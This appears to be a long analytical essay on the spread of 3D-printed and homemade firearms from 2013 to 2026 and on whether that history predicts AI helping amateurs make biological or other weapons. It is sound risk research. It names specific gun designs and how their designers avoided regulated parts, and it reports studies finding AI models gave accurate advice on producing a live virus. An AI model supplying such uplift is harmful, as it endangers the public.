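# What the spread of homemade firearms suggests about AI and the making of dangerous weapons

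## Homemade and printed firearms from 2013 to 2026

A printed firearm is a gun with at least one main component made on a 3D printer, a machine that builds solid objects from a digital file. The first widely known one, which appeared in May 2013, was a plastic pistol that fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. By 2026 hobbyists had published designs for semi-automatic weapons, police on several continents were seizing printed guns, and rebels in Myanmar had carried them in a civil war. This history interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because amateurs gained the means to make a working weapon within about a decade, largely over the internet. People disagree about whether AI could do something similar for other weapons, and part of the disagreement is about what happened with guns.

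Homemade guns go by several overlapping names. The US government calls any gun made outside a licensed factory, usually without a serial number, a "privately made firearm"; the press prefers "ghost gun". Diplomats and arms researchers often write of "craft production". *Unregulated Production* (2024), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses that term for everything from village gunsmithing to improvised and home-built weapons. All of these terms are broader than "printed firearm", so a police count of ghost guns does not show how many were printed.

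### Homemade guns before the printer

People without a factory were making guns long before 2013. In September 1942 Wacław Zawrotny, an engineer in occupied Poland, proposed a submachine gun to the Home Army, a Polish resistance force. It was to be simple enough for small workshops and inexperienced engineers to build. Neither Zawrotny nor his partner, Seweryn Wielanier, was a gun designer. They had drawings by April 1943 and a prototype by September, and the Home Army then sent the plans to workshops around the country. Final assembly took place in a Warsaw shop that officially made wire fencing. The Home Army ordered 1,300 of the guns, which it called Błyskawica ("lightning"), and got about 740. That was an impressive number for an underground army, though small by factory standards, and producing it took an organisation with engineers, premises and a chain of command.

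Other groups did much the same for the rest of the century, mostly where they could not buy or smuggle enough factory weapons. In Northern Ireland, the IRA imported most of its guns and made crude ones to cover shortages, while loyalist paramilitaries, who lacked comparable smuggling networks, built their own submachine guns. South American insurgents, among them Argentina's People's Revolutionary Army, made roughly 5,000 copies of a Swedish submachine gun. Chechen workshops produced a basic weapon for about $100 apiece, and fighters used it to ambush soldiers and police and take their better, factory-made guns.

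Criminals have also made guns or bought them from people who do. *Beyond State Control*, a report by the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, found that craft-made weapons account for most of the firearms used in crime in various places, and that in others gunsmithing is an established local trade that supports families. Criminals also use homemade guns in rich countries with strict gun laws. In New South Wales, such guns, many of poor quality, made up at least a tenth of the firearms that police confiscated in serious criminal investigations in 2014.

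Written instructions are also old. From the 1960s, small American publishers reworked unclassified US Army manuals into guides for civilians and sold them by mail order. Later, a British campaigner for universal gun ownership wrote a how-to book that inspired a string of imitations. Anyone with a postal address could get instructions for about fifty years before the first printed gun, but the instructions did not give readers the ability to do the workshop part.

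### What a 3D printer does and why it became cheap

The usual desktop 3D printer melts plastic and deposits it through a nozzle in thin layers that build up into an object. *Printing out Particle Detectors with 3D-Printers* (2013), a paper by physicists who hoped to make laboratory instruments this way, describes the process. The user draws or downloads a digital model, and a program cuts it into horizontal slices and converts them into movements for the machine. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report from the American gun-control campaign group Everytown, compares the procedure to sending a document to an office printer and notes that it is the same for a gun component as for a figurine.

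Industry had used 3D printers since the 1980s to make mock-ups. *Knowledge Reuse for Customization* (2017), a study of an online community that shares printable designs, reports that a printer cost $100,000 or more in the mid-1980s and as little as $200 thirty years later. The paper calls this a 500-fold reduction, though it compares an industrial machine with a hobbyist's.

Expired patents explain a good part of the fall in printer prices. According to a timeline from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Stratasys's patent on the melted-plastic method ran out in 2009, and the average price of such printers then dropped from $10,000 to less than $4,000. The law firm Finnegan (2013) wrote that the lapse of these patents "apparently spawned" the consumer boom, with machines going from thousands of dollars to hundreds in a few years. The lapse seems to be only part of the cause.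 Adrian Bowyer had started RepRap, an open project to design a printer that could print copies of itself, in 2005. Its volunteers had a working design by the time the patent expired and such printers could be sold legally, and some of the cheap machines that followed descended from it.

In 2013 several vendors offered desktop printers for under $2,000. By 2025, according to Everytown, a reliable entry-level model could cost as little as $250, came with a touch screen, and automatically made adjustments that earlier owners had to make by hand. Printers had improved for reasons unrelated to guns, and gun designers took advantage of that.

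### Capability diffusion, barriers and tacit knowledge

The printer's own history is an example of capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from a few skilled actors to many less skilled ones. In typesetting, for instance, a club that wanted a properly laid-out newsletter once had to pay a print shop, and now the club secretary does it on a word processor. A professional typesetter would find flaws in the result, but the members can read it. A capability can spread this way as long as the newcomers' work is good enough for their purposes, even if it falls short of the experts' work.

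A barrier is anything that stops a willing person from making a weapon, such as cost, skill, materials, law or fear of arrest. Removing one barrier can leave the others in place. For example, someone who wants to drive faces the price of a car, the lessons, the licence and the fine for driving without one, and a cheap second-hand car removes only the first. The definition is limited to willing people because a barrier makes no difference to anyone else, just as the price of cars doesn't stop people who never wanted to drive. Greatly lowering a barrier can therefore have little effect if it was stopping few people.

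Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. A bread recipe gives quantities and times, but many first loaves fail because the baker has not learned how the dough should feel. 3D printing also requires tacit knowledge. *Sculplexity* (2014) describes an attempt to print a sculpture from a computer model of forest fires. The print came out fairly well, apart from stray strings of plastic near the base, a common fault that users can often fix by adjusting the machine. The paper calls 3D printing "as much a craft as it is a science".

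Mail-order manuals told people how to make a gun by hand, so the result depended on the maker's skill. A design file drives a printer, and a well-adjusted printer makes the same shape for a novice as for an expert. The file and printer therefore replace some of a gunsmith's skill, but the person using them still needs the rest, including the ability to notice when a print has gone wrong.

### Three types of printed gun

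Researchers commonly sort printed guns by how much of the weapon the printer makes and where the rest comes from, using a typology from Armament Research Services, a technical consultancy on weapons.

A fully printed gun consists almost entirely of printed components. This type drew alarmed newspaper coverage in 2013, and it works worst because plastic stands up badly to the forces in a firearm. Experts sometimes disagree about whether a design is fully printed or a hybrid.

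A hybrid firearm combines printed components with ordinary, unregulated goods and needs no factory-made gun parts. Veilleux-Lepage (2025), in *Beyond the FGC-9*, an analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, rates hybrids as comparable to conventional firearms in reliability and durability. Hybrids suit countries with strict gun laws because their makers do not depend on factory parts. In much of Europe, the law controls the important parts of a gun as closely as the gun itself, so a maker who needs factory parts faces the same checks as a buyer.

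A parts-kit firearm combines a homemade frame, the piece that holds the others together, with factory-made parts. It is popular in the United States because American law has generally treated the frame or receiver as "the firearm". The serial number goes on that piece and the background check applies to its sale, while shops can sell most of the other parts much like any other goods. Everytown calls parts-kit guns the most common type of printed firearm in the US. They are also the most reliable type, since nearly all the parts that have to withstand stress are factory-made. In countries that restrict those parts, a homemade frame is far less useful.

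The frame of a parts-kit firearm does not have to be printed. For years American retailers sold nearly finished frames for customers to complete at home, and a gun built that way is a ghost gun but not a printed one. The type of gun also affects what it can show about amateurs. Someone who assembles a parts-kit firearm has made one component, the one that American law regulates. A working hybrid is much better evidence that a person without a gun factory can make a modern weapon.

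### From the Liberator to the Urutau

In 2012 Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, and associates in the group Defense Distributed began raising money for a printable gun. Wilson is a crypto-anarchist, someone who hopes that encryption and computer networks will put people beyond the reach of government, and the gun was as much a political demonstration as a weapon. On 5 May 2013 the group released the files for the Liberator, a fully printed single-shot pistol, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two reporters from the *Mail on Sunday* had printed the components on a £1,700 machine and carried them onto a Eurostar train in London.

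The download figure became the best-known number in this history, but it reflects curiosity more than how many people armed themselves. Downloading the files was free and took seconds. Printing the Liberator required a machine that few households owned, and the pistol was likely to break after a handful of shots. Everytown, which campaigns for tighter gun controls and has no motive to understate the danger, describes the Liberator as more a theoretical threat than a practical one.

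A 2023 survey by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, summarised by Everytown, traced when designers had published printed-gun plans on the open web. In 2013, fully printed guns were the most common type. The number of new plans fell in 2017 and 2018, began to rise quickly in 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022. By then, hybrid and parts-kit designs had become more common than fully printed ones. Printers had also become cheaper and easier to use, and designers had formed online groups to test and improve one another's work.

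The most influential product of those groups was the FGC-9, a hybrid semi-automatic carbine released in 2020. (The first three letters stand for an obscene slogan against gun control.) Its designer, Jacob Duygu, used the pseudonym JStark1809 and wrote for readers outside the United States, using metric units. He drew on an earlier printed gun, which still needed some parts that were hard to get in countries that restricted them, or hard to make without a machine shop. The FGC-9 used nothing that European law regulated. A revised version followed in 2021, and other designers, most of them also outside the US, built on it. In Myanmar, rebels fighting the military junta used printed guns and other homemade weapons to train recruits and to capture better arms from the army, much as the Chechens had done with their workshop guns.

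The Urutau, another hybrid carbine descended from the FGC-9, was released on 21 August 2024. Its designer lived in Brazil and could not test the gun there, so volunteers, mostly in the United States, fired it and reported back. Veilleux-Lepage calls the release a potential watershed because the gun was reportedly much easier to build than the FGC-9 and came with a political manifesto that presents gun ownership as a universal human right. This judgement is tentative and dates from less than five months after the release. It is better evidence of what the designers were aiming at than of how many people went on to build the gun.

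The manifesto also sets out three aims that the designers admit no existing design, including their own, fully met. As Veilleux-Lepage summarises them, they wanted a gun that ordinary people could practically make, that governments could not effectively regulate, and that performed as well as a professionally manufactured one. A gun from a well-equipped machine shop performs well and is hard to regulate, but most people cannot afford the shop or do the work. Most people can make a crude improvised gun, but it performs badly. The designers' example of a crude gun was the homemade weapon that killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, which was not based on this line of designs. Abe's killer needed the weapon to work only once, at close range, so a low-quality gun was enough.

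### The Thompson killing and the position in 2026

On 4 December 2024 Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. His homemade gun had a printed frame, and Everytown believes the killing was how many Americans first learned that printed guns existed. Mangione pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges on 14 August 2026 and told the court that he had made the gun with the help of a 3D printer, according to The Vindicator's *Mangione pleads guilty in case of CEO killing* (2026). His federal sentencing is due on 18 December, according to Miller's *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (2026). A separate New York murder case is still pending, though the defence wants the judge to dismiss it.

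The case showed that a printed gun could be used in a high-profile killing. It is weaker evidence that printing gives people access to guns they could not otherwise get. The United States has a vast market in factory guns, legal and illegal, and nothing in the plea indicates that Mangione could not have obtained a gun some other way.

UNIDIR's *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), published in June as a new UN expert group met in New York, reports that production had risen significantly since 2020, above all in North America, Western Europe, Australia and Latin America. Organised crime groups and traffickers did most of it, and knowledge spreading online was making production easier still. The paper nonetheless describes printed weapons as "still on the periphery of the illicit arms spectrum".

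Police reports from later in the year fit both halves of that description. New Zealand officers seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed gun parts in one week of October, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). It is unclear from this count how many working guns the parts would have made. In Germany, a police union warned at the start of December that officers were coming across illegally printed guns nationwide, according to *Polizeigewerkschaft warnt vor 3D-gedruckten Waffen* (2026). The warning is a sign of concern among officers, but it is weak evidence of how many printed guns there are.

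New York City's record is more informative because ghost gun seizures there have fallen since 2024, while police say they are still seeing more printed ones. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that police had seized 199 ghost guns by 10 August 2026, down from 304 by the same date in 2024. Ghost guns of all kinds made up about 6% of the firearms police had seized in 2026. A police spokesperson credited the decline to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and restrictions on shipments into the city.

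## The view that printed guns are a warning about AI

Some people look at the history of printed guns and conclude that experts were too quick to dismiss amateurs. They worry that experts are making the same mistake about other weapons, now that anyone can ask an AI model for technical advice. The argument has five steps:

1. Experts said that amateurs lacked the skill to make a useful gun with a printer.
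2. Motivated amateurs pooled their efforts and designed around the parts that governments controlled.
3. Written guidance and online help took the place of training.
4. AI offers the same kind of help privately, at any hour and on any subject.
5. So the skill barriers to other weapons may fall sooner than experts expect.

Writers on guns, 3D printing and biological weapons have each contributed parts of this argument, often without having the other parts in mind.

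### From printers to AI

Arms-control researchers worried about hobbyists with 3D printers well before they worried about chatbots. The United States had long tried to contain nuclear weapons through export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. In *Evaluating WMD Proliferation Risks at the Nexus of Manufacturing Tools and Methods*, Dalnoki-Veress (2016) outlined a project at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies to examine whether hobbyists could now make some of those goods themselves.

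In October 2017, Shaw, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues published the resulting report, *WMD Proliferation Risks at the Nexus of 3D Printing and DIY Communities*. They examined how far a 3D printer could produce a set of export-controlled items that have both civilian and weapons uses, and whether the communities that use and promote 3D printing add to the risk. The Institute's short description of the report mentions neither guns nor AI. The report's contribution to the later argument is the worry that controls on buying become ineffective once people can make the goods at home. Shaw has made a similar point about "makerspaces", shared workshops that could bring advanced production "to a neighborhood near you".

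*WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing* (2019), a follow-up report by Christopher Daase and colleagues published two years later, added AI to the discussion. The relevant kind of AI at the time was generative design, in which software takes a list of requirements and proposes many shapes for an object, and a person picks from them. Scientific American's *3-D Printers Could Help Spread Weapons of Mass Destruction* quotes Dalnoki-Veress, a co-author of the report, as saying that the skill needed to develop equipment for nuclear weapons "might be taken out of the hands of a human". The article moves from guns to AI, saying that anyone with the right machine and blueprints can make a handgun in the living room, "and firearms are just the beginning".

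The researchers were more guarded, and much of their concern was about governments. They feared that a state could speed up an existing missile programme, or start a new weapons programme without the purchases that inspectors watch for. According to the Middlebury Institute's own article on the report, the threats were not imminent, and the researchers called some of them "less likely or even speculative". Giacomo Persi Paoli, who had studied printed small arms for the United Nations, told Scientific American that the warning was plausible but that a weapon was very unlikely to come out of a printer ready to use. Professional engineers were in charge of the best-known successes of generative design at the time, a car bracket and a prototype NASA lander.

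Other writers moved from printed guns to printed weapons of mass destruction without discussing AI. Daniel Tirone and James Gilley of Louisiana State University predicted that printing would let people avoid background checks on guns and "one day" print chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Reason's *With 3D-Printed Guns Beyond Control, DIY Nukes Are the Chic New Concern* quotes the prediction to mock it. A more careful post on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog also predicted that printing would cause problems for nuclear controls "sooner than it is currently believed".

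The obvious weakness of these predictions is that a printer only shapes material. Martin Pfeiffer, who studies the anthropology of nuclear war, pointed out to Scientific American that nobody can print the nuclear material for a bomb. The newer argument about AI avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on printers making the other weapons. Instead, it applies a lesson from the gun case, about how amateurs acquire skill, to a technology that gives advice.

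### What the gun case contributes

The lesson starts with people underestimating printed guns. In a May 2013 headline that Everytown cites, the technology news site The Register called the Liberator "Proof That You Can't Make a Working Gun in a 3D Printer". In 2018, two years before the FGC-9 appeared, an article in Fortune said that "a significant knowledge and craftsmanship barrier" remained despite online instructions. In June 2026 UNIDIR wrote that developments that "seemed like a chimaera [fantasy] a decade ago" had become real.

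The sceptics of 2013 were largely right about the Liberator, but they were wrong to treat the first printed gun as a guide to later ones. Veillon (2026), in *From Filament to Firepower*, recalls that many people treated the Liberator as a political stunt, and calls the pace of what came next "easy to miss". Anyone who tests a current AI model, finds it inadequate and concludes that the danger is remote could be making the same mistake.

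Still, a headline and a magazine article are weak evidence of what experts believed, and UNIDIR doesn't identify who thought printed guns were a fantasy. Some people in 2013 overestimated the threat. Lord West, a former British security minister, warned that the Liberator was "going to be a real problem", according to *Printing Terror*.

The claim that amateurs pooled their efforts has better support. Veillon writes that the online groups "mirrored open source software development more than traditional gunsmithing", with volunteers improving on one another's published designs. No member needed all the skills, and the Urutau's designer didn't even need a place to shoot. UNIDIR also describes a strong shift towards designs that need no government-regulated components.

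That shift is the most worrying part of the gun case for anyone who relies on controls. Restricting a component works only while people need it to make the weapon, and legislators choose what to restrict based on how people make the weapon now. The gun designers responded by designing guns that need none of the restricted parts. If amateurs with AI could do the same for other weapons, controls that look sound today might fail without anybody breaking them.

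The claim that guidance replaced training is harder to judge. A Middlebury article on guns in schools says technical advances have "made firearm manufacturing accessible to minors", who presumably have no gunsmith training. But one of its examples is a North Carolina teenager whose printed gun did not work, and it notes that no school shooting had yet involved a printed firearm. Participants in a workshop run by the Stanley Center (2019), an American peace and security organisation, expected 3D printing to bring "a shift, not elimination" of tacit knowledge in manufacturing, with less need for some conventional skills and more need for computer-aided design. They were discussing industry, but their conclusion also fits guns. Online help may have made the remaining skills easier to learn without making them unnecessary.

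### What AI would add

In 2020 a person who had trouble making a printed gun had to find the right forum, explain the problem to strangers and wait for an answer. The forum existed because thousands of people enjoy guns, and in the United States many of them can legally make and fire their own. No such hobby exists for biological or chemical weapons, and the police would soon investigate anyone who tried to start one in public. This could be why amateurs have made so much more progress with guns. An AI model could provide some of the help that the forum did, even for weapons that have no forum, which is the strongest reason to think that AI could help amateurs make similar progress with those weapons.

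Help from an AI model would be private in that no other hobbyist needs to know about it, but companies that run the models can still refuse requests and look for signs of misuse.

People who study biological risks already describe AI in these terms. Harvard's Belfer Center considers "barrier reduction" the most immediate way AI could aid the misuse of biology, partly because models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors".

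### Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most developed case against the idea that the need for skill will protect us. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the American research organisation RAND published on 31 December, they argue that safety assessments of AI models create a false sense of security. Assessors assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which they conclude a model cannot supply because it deals in words. Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that such knowledge is needed.

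*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), one of the reassuring assessments, concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access alone. One reason was that information is not enough to cause harm, because an attacker must also make and release something physical. Brent and McKelvey reply that a model can also talk a person through much of the physical work.

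They support this with two historical cases. The first is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the paper, Breivik had no real scientific training and learned from material on the internet. Written instructions were not enough, so he had to choose between alternatives, adapt to what he could get and work out why a step had failed, all without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey judge that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. They reason that if an untrained person has already taught himself the harder task, nobody should count on a lack of training to prevent the easier one.

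The case does show that a determined person can pick up practical skill alone, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The paper discusses Breivik because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave a record. The ranking of the two tasks is also disputable, since a task with fewer steps can be harder to learn if the learner can't see what went wrong. Breivik also had no AI, and if the internet was enough for him, the uplift from AI (how much more a person achieves with it than with the best other help available) might be small for someone equally persistent. Brent and McKelvey answer that AI enlarges the pool of people who could do such work, which would include people less patient than Breivik.

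Their second case is a set of past efforts to document how to produce viruses that cause contagious disease. Brent and McKelvey's argument here depends on defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily express, so a skill stops being tacit once somebody has written it down. They break the work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can describe each one.

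This shows that much of the knowledge can be written down, but not that a beginner could use it. Readers of the mail-order gun manuals still had to learn workshop skills. A model has one advantage over a manual, because its user can describe a failure and ask what to do next.

Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024, one of them open-weight (anyone can download and run it), about producing a live virus. They found the advice accurate and concluded that such models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They tested only what the models wrote, not whether a novice could have used it in a laboratory. Newer models presumably give better answers. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that cover every element of success, though in an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), they acknowledged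 that such benchmarks might already be too late to do much good.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin (2026) that some experts had expected AI to need a few more years to make progress on tacit knowledge. They were surprised when models outscored virologists on a test of troubleshooting. Moulange described the reaction as "It looks like we're here already." But he also said that researchers had looked for uplift among novices and had not really found it, and that people with some expertise seemed to gain most. This complicates the comparison with guns, because that comparison is supposed to be about amateurs.

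### Who actually makes the comparison

Few of these writers use guns to predict what AI will do. Scientific American's article comes closest, moving from homemade handguns to AI taking over skilled work. The others discuss the two dangers together, which is a weaker claim than saying that one predicts the other. Cronin (2020), in *Power to the People*, places 3D printing and AI among the technologies that give ordinary people means of violence once reserved for states. Police Chief Magazine's *Confronting Terrorist Innovation* describes AI and printed weapons as "related, yet distinct" trends in terrorism, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that language models could help people adapt printable designs for sensitive components.

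The other sources supply premises for the argument. Veillon writes about guns and war. UNIDIR's paper is also about guns, and mentions AI only as something that might help the authorities detect illegal designs and trafficking. RAND's summary of Brent and McKelvey's paper doesn't mention guns. Brent and McKelvey reach much the same conclusion as the five-step argument, but they argue from the example of a bomb-maker and from virology, so their case doesn't depend on the FGC-9.

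### Which premises evidence can test

Testing whether experts underestimated amateurs requires collecting dated predictions, including the alarmed ones, and checking them against what happened. If the alarmists were wrong as often as the sceptics, the gun case would be a reason to distrust forecasts in general, but would give no particular reason to expect barriers to fall earlier than predicted.

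It is well established that designers worked together and avoided regulated parts. It is less clear how much skill they started with, which matters because a few capable designers can serve many unskilled users. It is also uncertain how much of the users' success came from guidance. Some of it came from the printer, which made parts for them, and a chatbot can't do that. If the printer accounts for most of their success, printed guns are weaker evidence of what advice alone can do.

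AI is available at any hour. To test whether its help is good enough to replace a teacher or a forum of experienced people, researchers can give some people AI and others only a web search, then compare what they manage to do.

The conclusion is a forecast, and it assumes something the five steps leave out, that other weapons resemble guns in two ways: lack of skill is what stops people from making them, and there is some way around the controlled materials, as there was around the controlled gun parts. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* disputes this assumption for biological weapons, arguing that they also depend on tacit knowledge, on fitting the stages of development together and on an organisation that can last.

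## The views that know-how or demand still limits dangerous manufacturing

Sceptics reject the warning for two reasons. Some argue that printed guns spread because guns are simple, old machines, while other weapons take laboratory skill, teamwork and production at scale, which neither a printer nor a chatbot can supply. Others argue that hardly anyone wants such weapons, and that the few who do usually settle for something easier. Someone can hold both views, but they lead to different forecasts. Better teaching should produce more attacks if a lack of skill stops people, but should change little if a lack of interest does.

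### The know-how view and the atomic bomb

People who think know-how still limits dangerous manufacturing can accept the whole account of how homemade guns spread. On their view, guns were already easy to make, and 3D printers made them easier. Polish resistance workshops made submachine guns under occupation, using a design by two people who were not gun designers. Anyone who builds a gun can also fire it and find out at once whether it works.

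The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of bomb designers to argue that making the bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the argument about AI depends on whether such knowledge can be written down, because a model that works in words could pass on a skill once somebody had described it, but would be little help with one that nobody can describe.

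The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory designing the bomb at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

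Countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb also struggled. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but they took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

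Missing skill may not fully explain the Soviet delay, because the country also had to build a nuclear industry in the ruins of a war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a case without that difficulty. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, was founded in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. However, Livermore's designers were trying new ideas instead of copying old ones, which may also explain the failures.

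MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft. They estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. But they conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on the difficulty of building a reliable arsenal of bombs than a single crude one.

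### Why biological weapons programmes fell short

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extended the argument to biology. She found that the right information and experts had not been enough for past programmes to succeed. Results also depended on how well managers organised the work and whether people could share what they knew, and secrecy made both harder.

Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese doomsday cult. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of scholars' reviews of the book, summarises their problems. The American programme was poorly coordinated and had low priority, and after almost thirty years it had not produced a weapon that suited the military. Soviet scientists worked under rigid plans and sometimes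 faked results. Iraq replaced capable scientists with party loyalists. The cult had similar problems and also lacked the support of a state.

Her later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes the most telling case. A Soviet institute in Russia designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a state-funded production plant in Kazakhstan. The instructions were complete by any ordinary standard and the plant's staff were trained professionals, but they could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Production took five years, and adapting the method to local conditions took three more years of testing, even with the designers' help.

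Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such failures by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals hold some of it and may not know they have it, while some is spread across a team, so that no member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. If she is right, a lone person with a very good adviser still lacks knowledge that a working group would have.

The reviewers admired the book but found a weakness. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who calls the lone terrorist with a basement weapon of mass destruction "a complete Hollywood fantasy", complained that the book never defines success. The Soviet programme had an accidental leak in 1979 that, in his judgement, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet years later it was still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon. The book counts South Africa's programme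 as a failure, although it supplied the assassination weapons that the government had asked for. An army wants a weapon that it can store, aim and rely on. A programme that fails by that standard can still be dangerous, just as a gun too crude for an army was enough to kill Shinzo Abe.

### Kenney on manuals and practice

Michael Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) makes a related case about much simpler weapons. It distinguishes the Greek concepts of techne, technical knowledge that a manual can set out step by step, and métis, the practical knack people get from doing something themselves, often in a particular place. Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well but métis poorly, which may be why Islamist terrorists had made so little use of the internet for training.

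Kenney's article for the National Institute of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), draws on five months of interviews with militants, police and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain. It contrasts two British plots. The doctors behind the failed car bombings of 2007 were well educated but lacked the bomb-making skill of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport two years earlier. Practice would have helped, but it exposes plotters to the police. Some trainers let students fire a weapon only on the last day, which kept the group hidden but left its members unskilled.

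This point about exposure may be Kenney's most useful contribution, because it links two barriers that people usually list separately. People who fear arrest practise less, which keeps their skill low. Many American gun hobbyists can practise legally, so their success is poor evidence that people who have to hide could learn as much online.

Kenney's conclusion has held up less well as a general rule about the internet. He was writing about one kind of militant, under heavy surveillance, before people could ask chatbots questions. The year after he wrote, Anders Breivik bombed Oslo, having taught himself from online material.

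### A record of false alarms

In her Georgetown essay, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also writes that since the 1980s commentators have expected each new biotechnology, including synthetic biology and gene editing, to let untrained people make weapons. AI is the latest technology to prompt this warning. According to Amesh Adalja's *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No fatal biological attack followed in those years. Adalja admits to having presented the standard story "countless times" in lectures.

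Repeated false alarms are a fair reason to discount the next one, but only if it resembles them. The earlier inventions were mostly tools for people who already had laboratory skills, whereas a chatbot can explain things to people who don't. We also can't conclude from the lack of attacks that skill was the obstacle, because attacks would have been rare anyway if few people wanted to carry one out.

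### The reply that AI is more than a manual

People who take the warning seriously, including Brent and McKelvey, reply that a model, unlike a document, can help when something goes wrong. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that a current model could help a group avoid some of Aum Shinrikyo's known mistakes. Models have also beaten experts on a virology troubleshooting test written by the non-profit SecureBio. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggests why in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He says people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can. On this account, some of the knowledge that sceptics thought couldn't be written down already had been, in thousands of different places.

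Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect advice does not teach manual skill. An early trial supports her. Transformer reports that 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 model or the internet alone. Only 5–7% of each group finished the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a newer one.

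Dennis offers a better objection to the know-how view, one that doesn't depend on chatbots. He agrees that tacit knowledge matters, but calls the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because manufacturers build skill into equipment over time. His example is a DNA technique that once worked only for a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. Similarly, 3D printers now do part of a gunsmith's work. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, stresses how much of biology people learn by apprenticeship. Yet Olvera reports in *Tacit Knowledge* that even the most sceptical interviewees expected AI-guided laboratory robots to eventually make such expertise easier to transfer.

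The reply therefore refutes the view that tacit knowledge is a permanent defence. It does not show that beginners can already get past the barrier, and it barely addresses the claim about teams. The know-how view still holds as a claim about timing, because the need for skill still slows people down. Nobody has measured this delay well, and it is probably shrinking.

### The demand view

The demand view starts from how rare terrorism is. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that it isn't more common because most people don't want to do it and are busy. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Many more people have advanced training now than in 2001, when letters carrying a biological agent killed five Americans, but no biological attack in the country has killed as many since.

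Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts the 2001 anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. She explains this partly by how hard biological weapons are to make and partly by how poorly they work as weapons. An attacker can't control when a contagious disease spreads or whom it reaches, and can't protect friends without giving the plan away. People who want to cause harm still weigh a weapon's drawbacks against its benefits, and for almost any aim a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

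Olvera also argues that an AI model that helps with planning and logistics helps with the easier weapons too. If everything becomes easier at once, a biological weapon may still be the worst choice for an attacker. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, similarly argued that terrorist groups constantly trade off time, resources and priorities, and will often prefer a simple attack with a dramatic effect to a complicated weapon that may never work.

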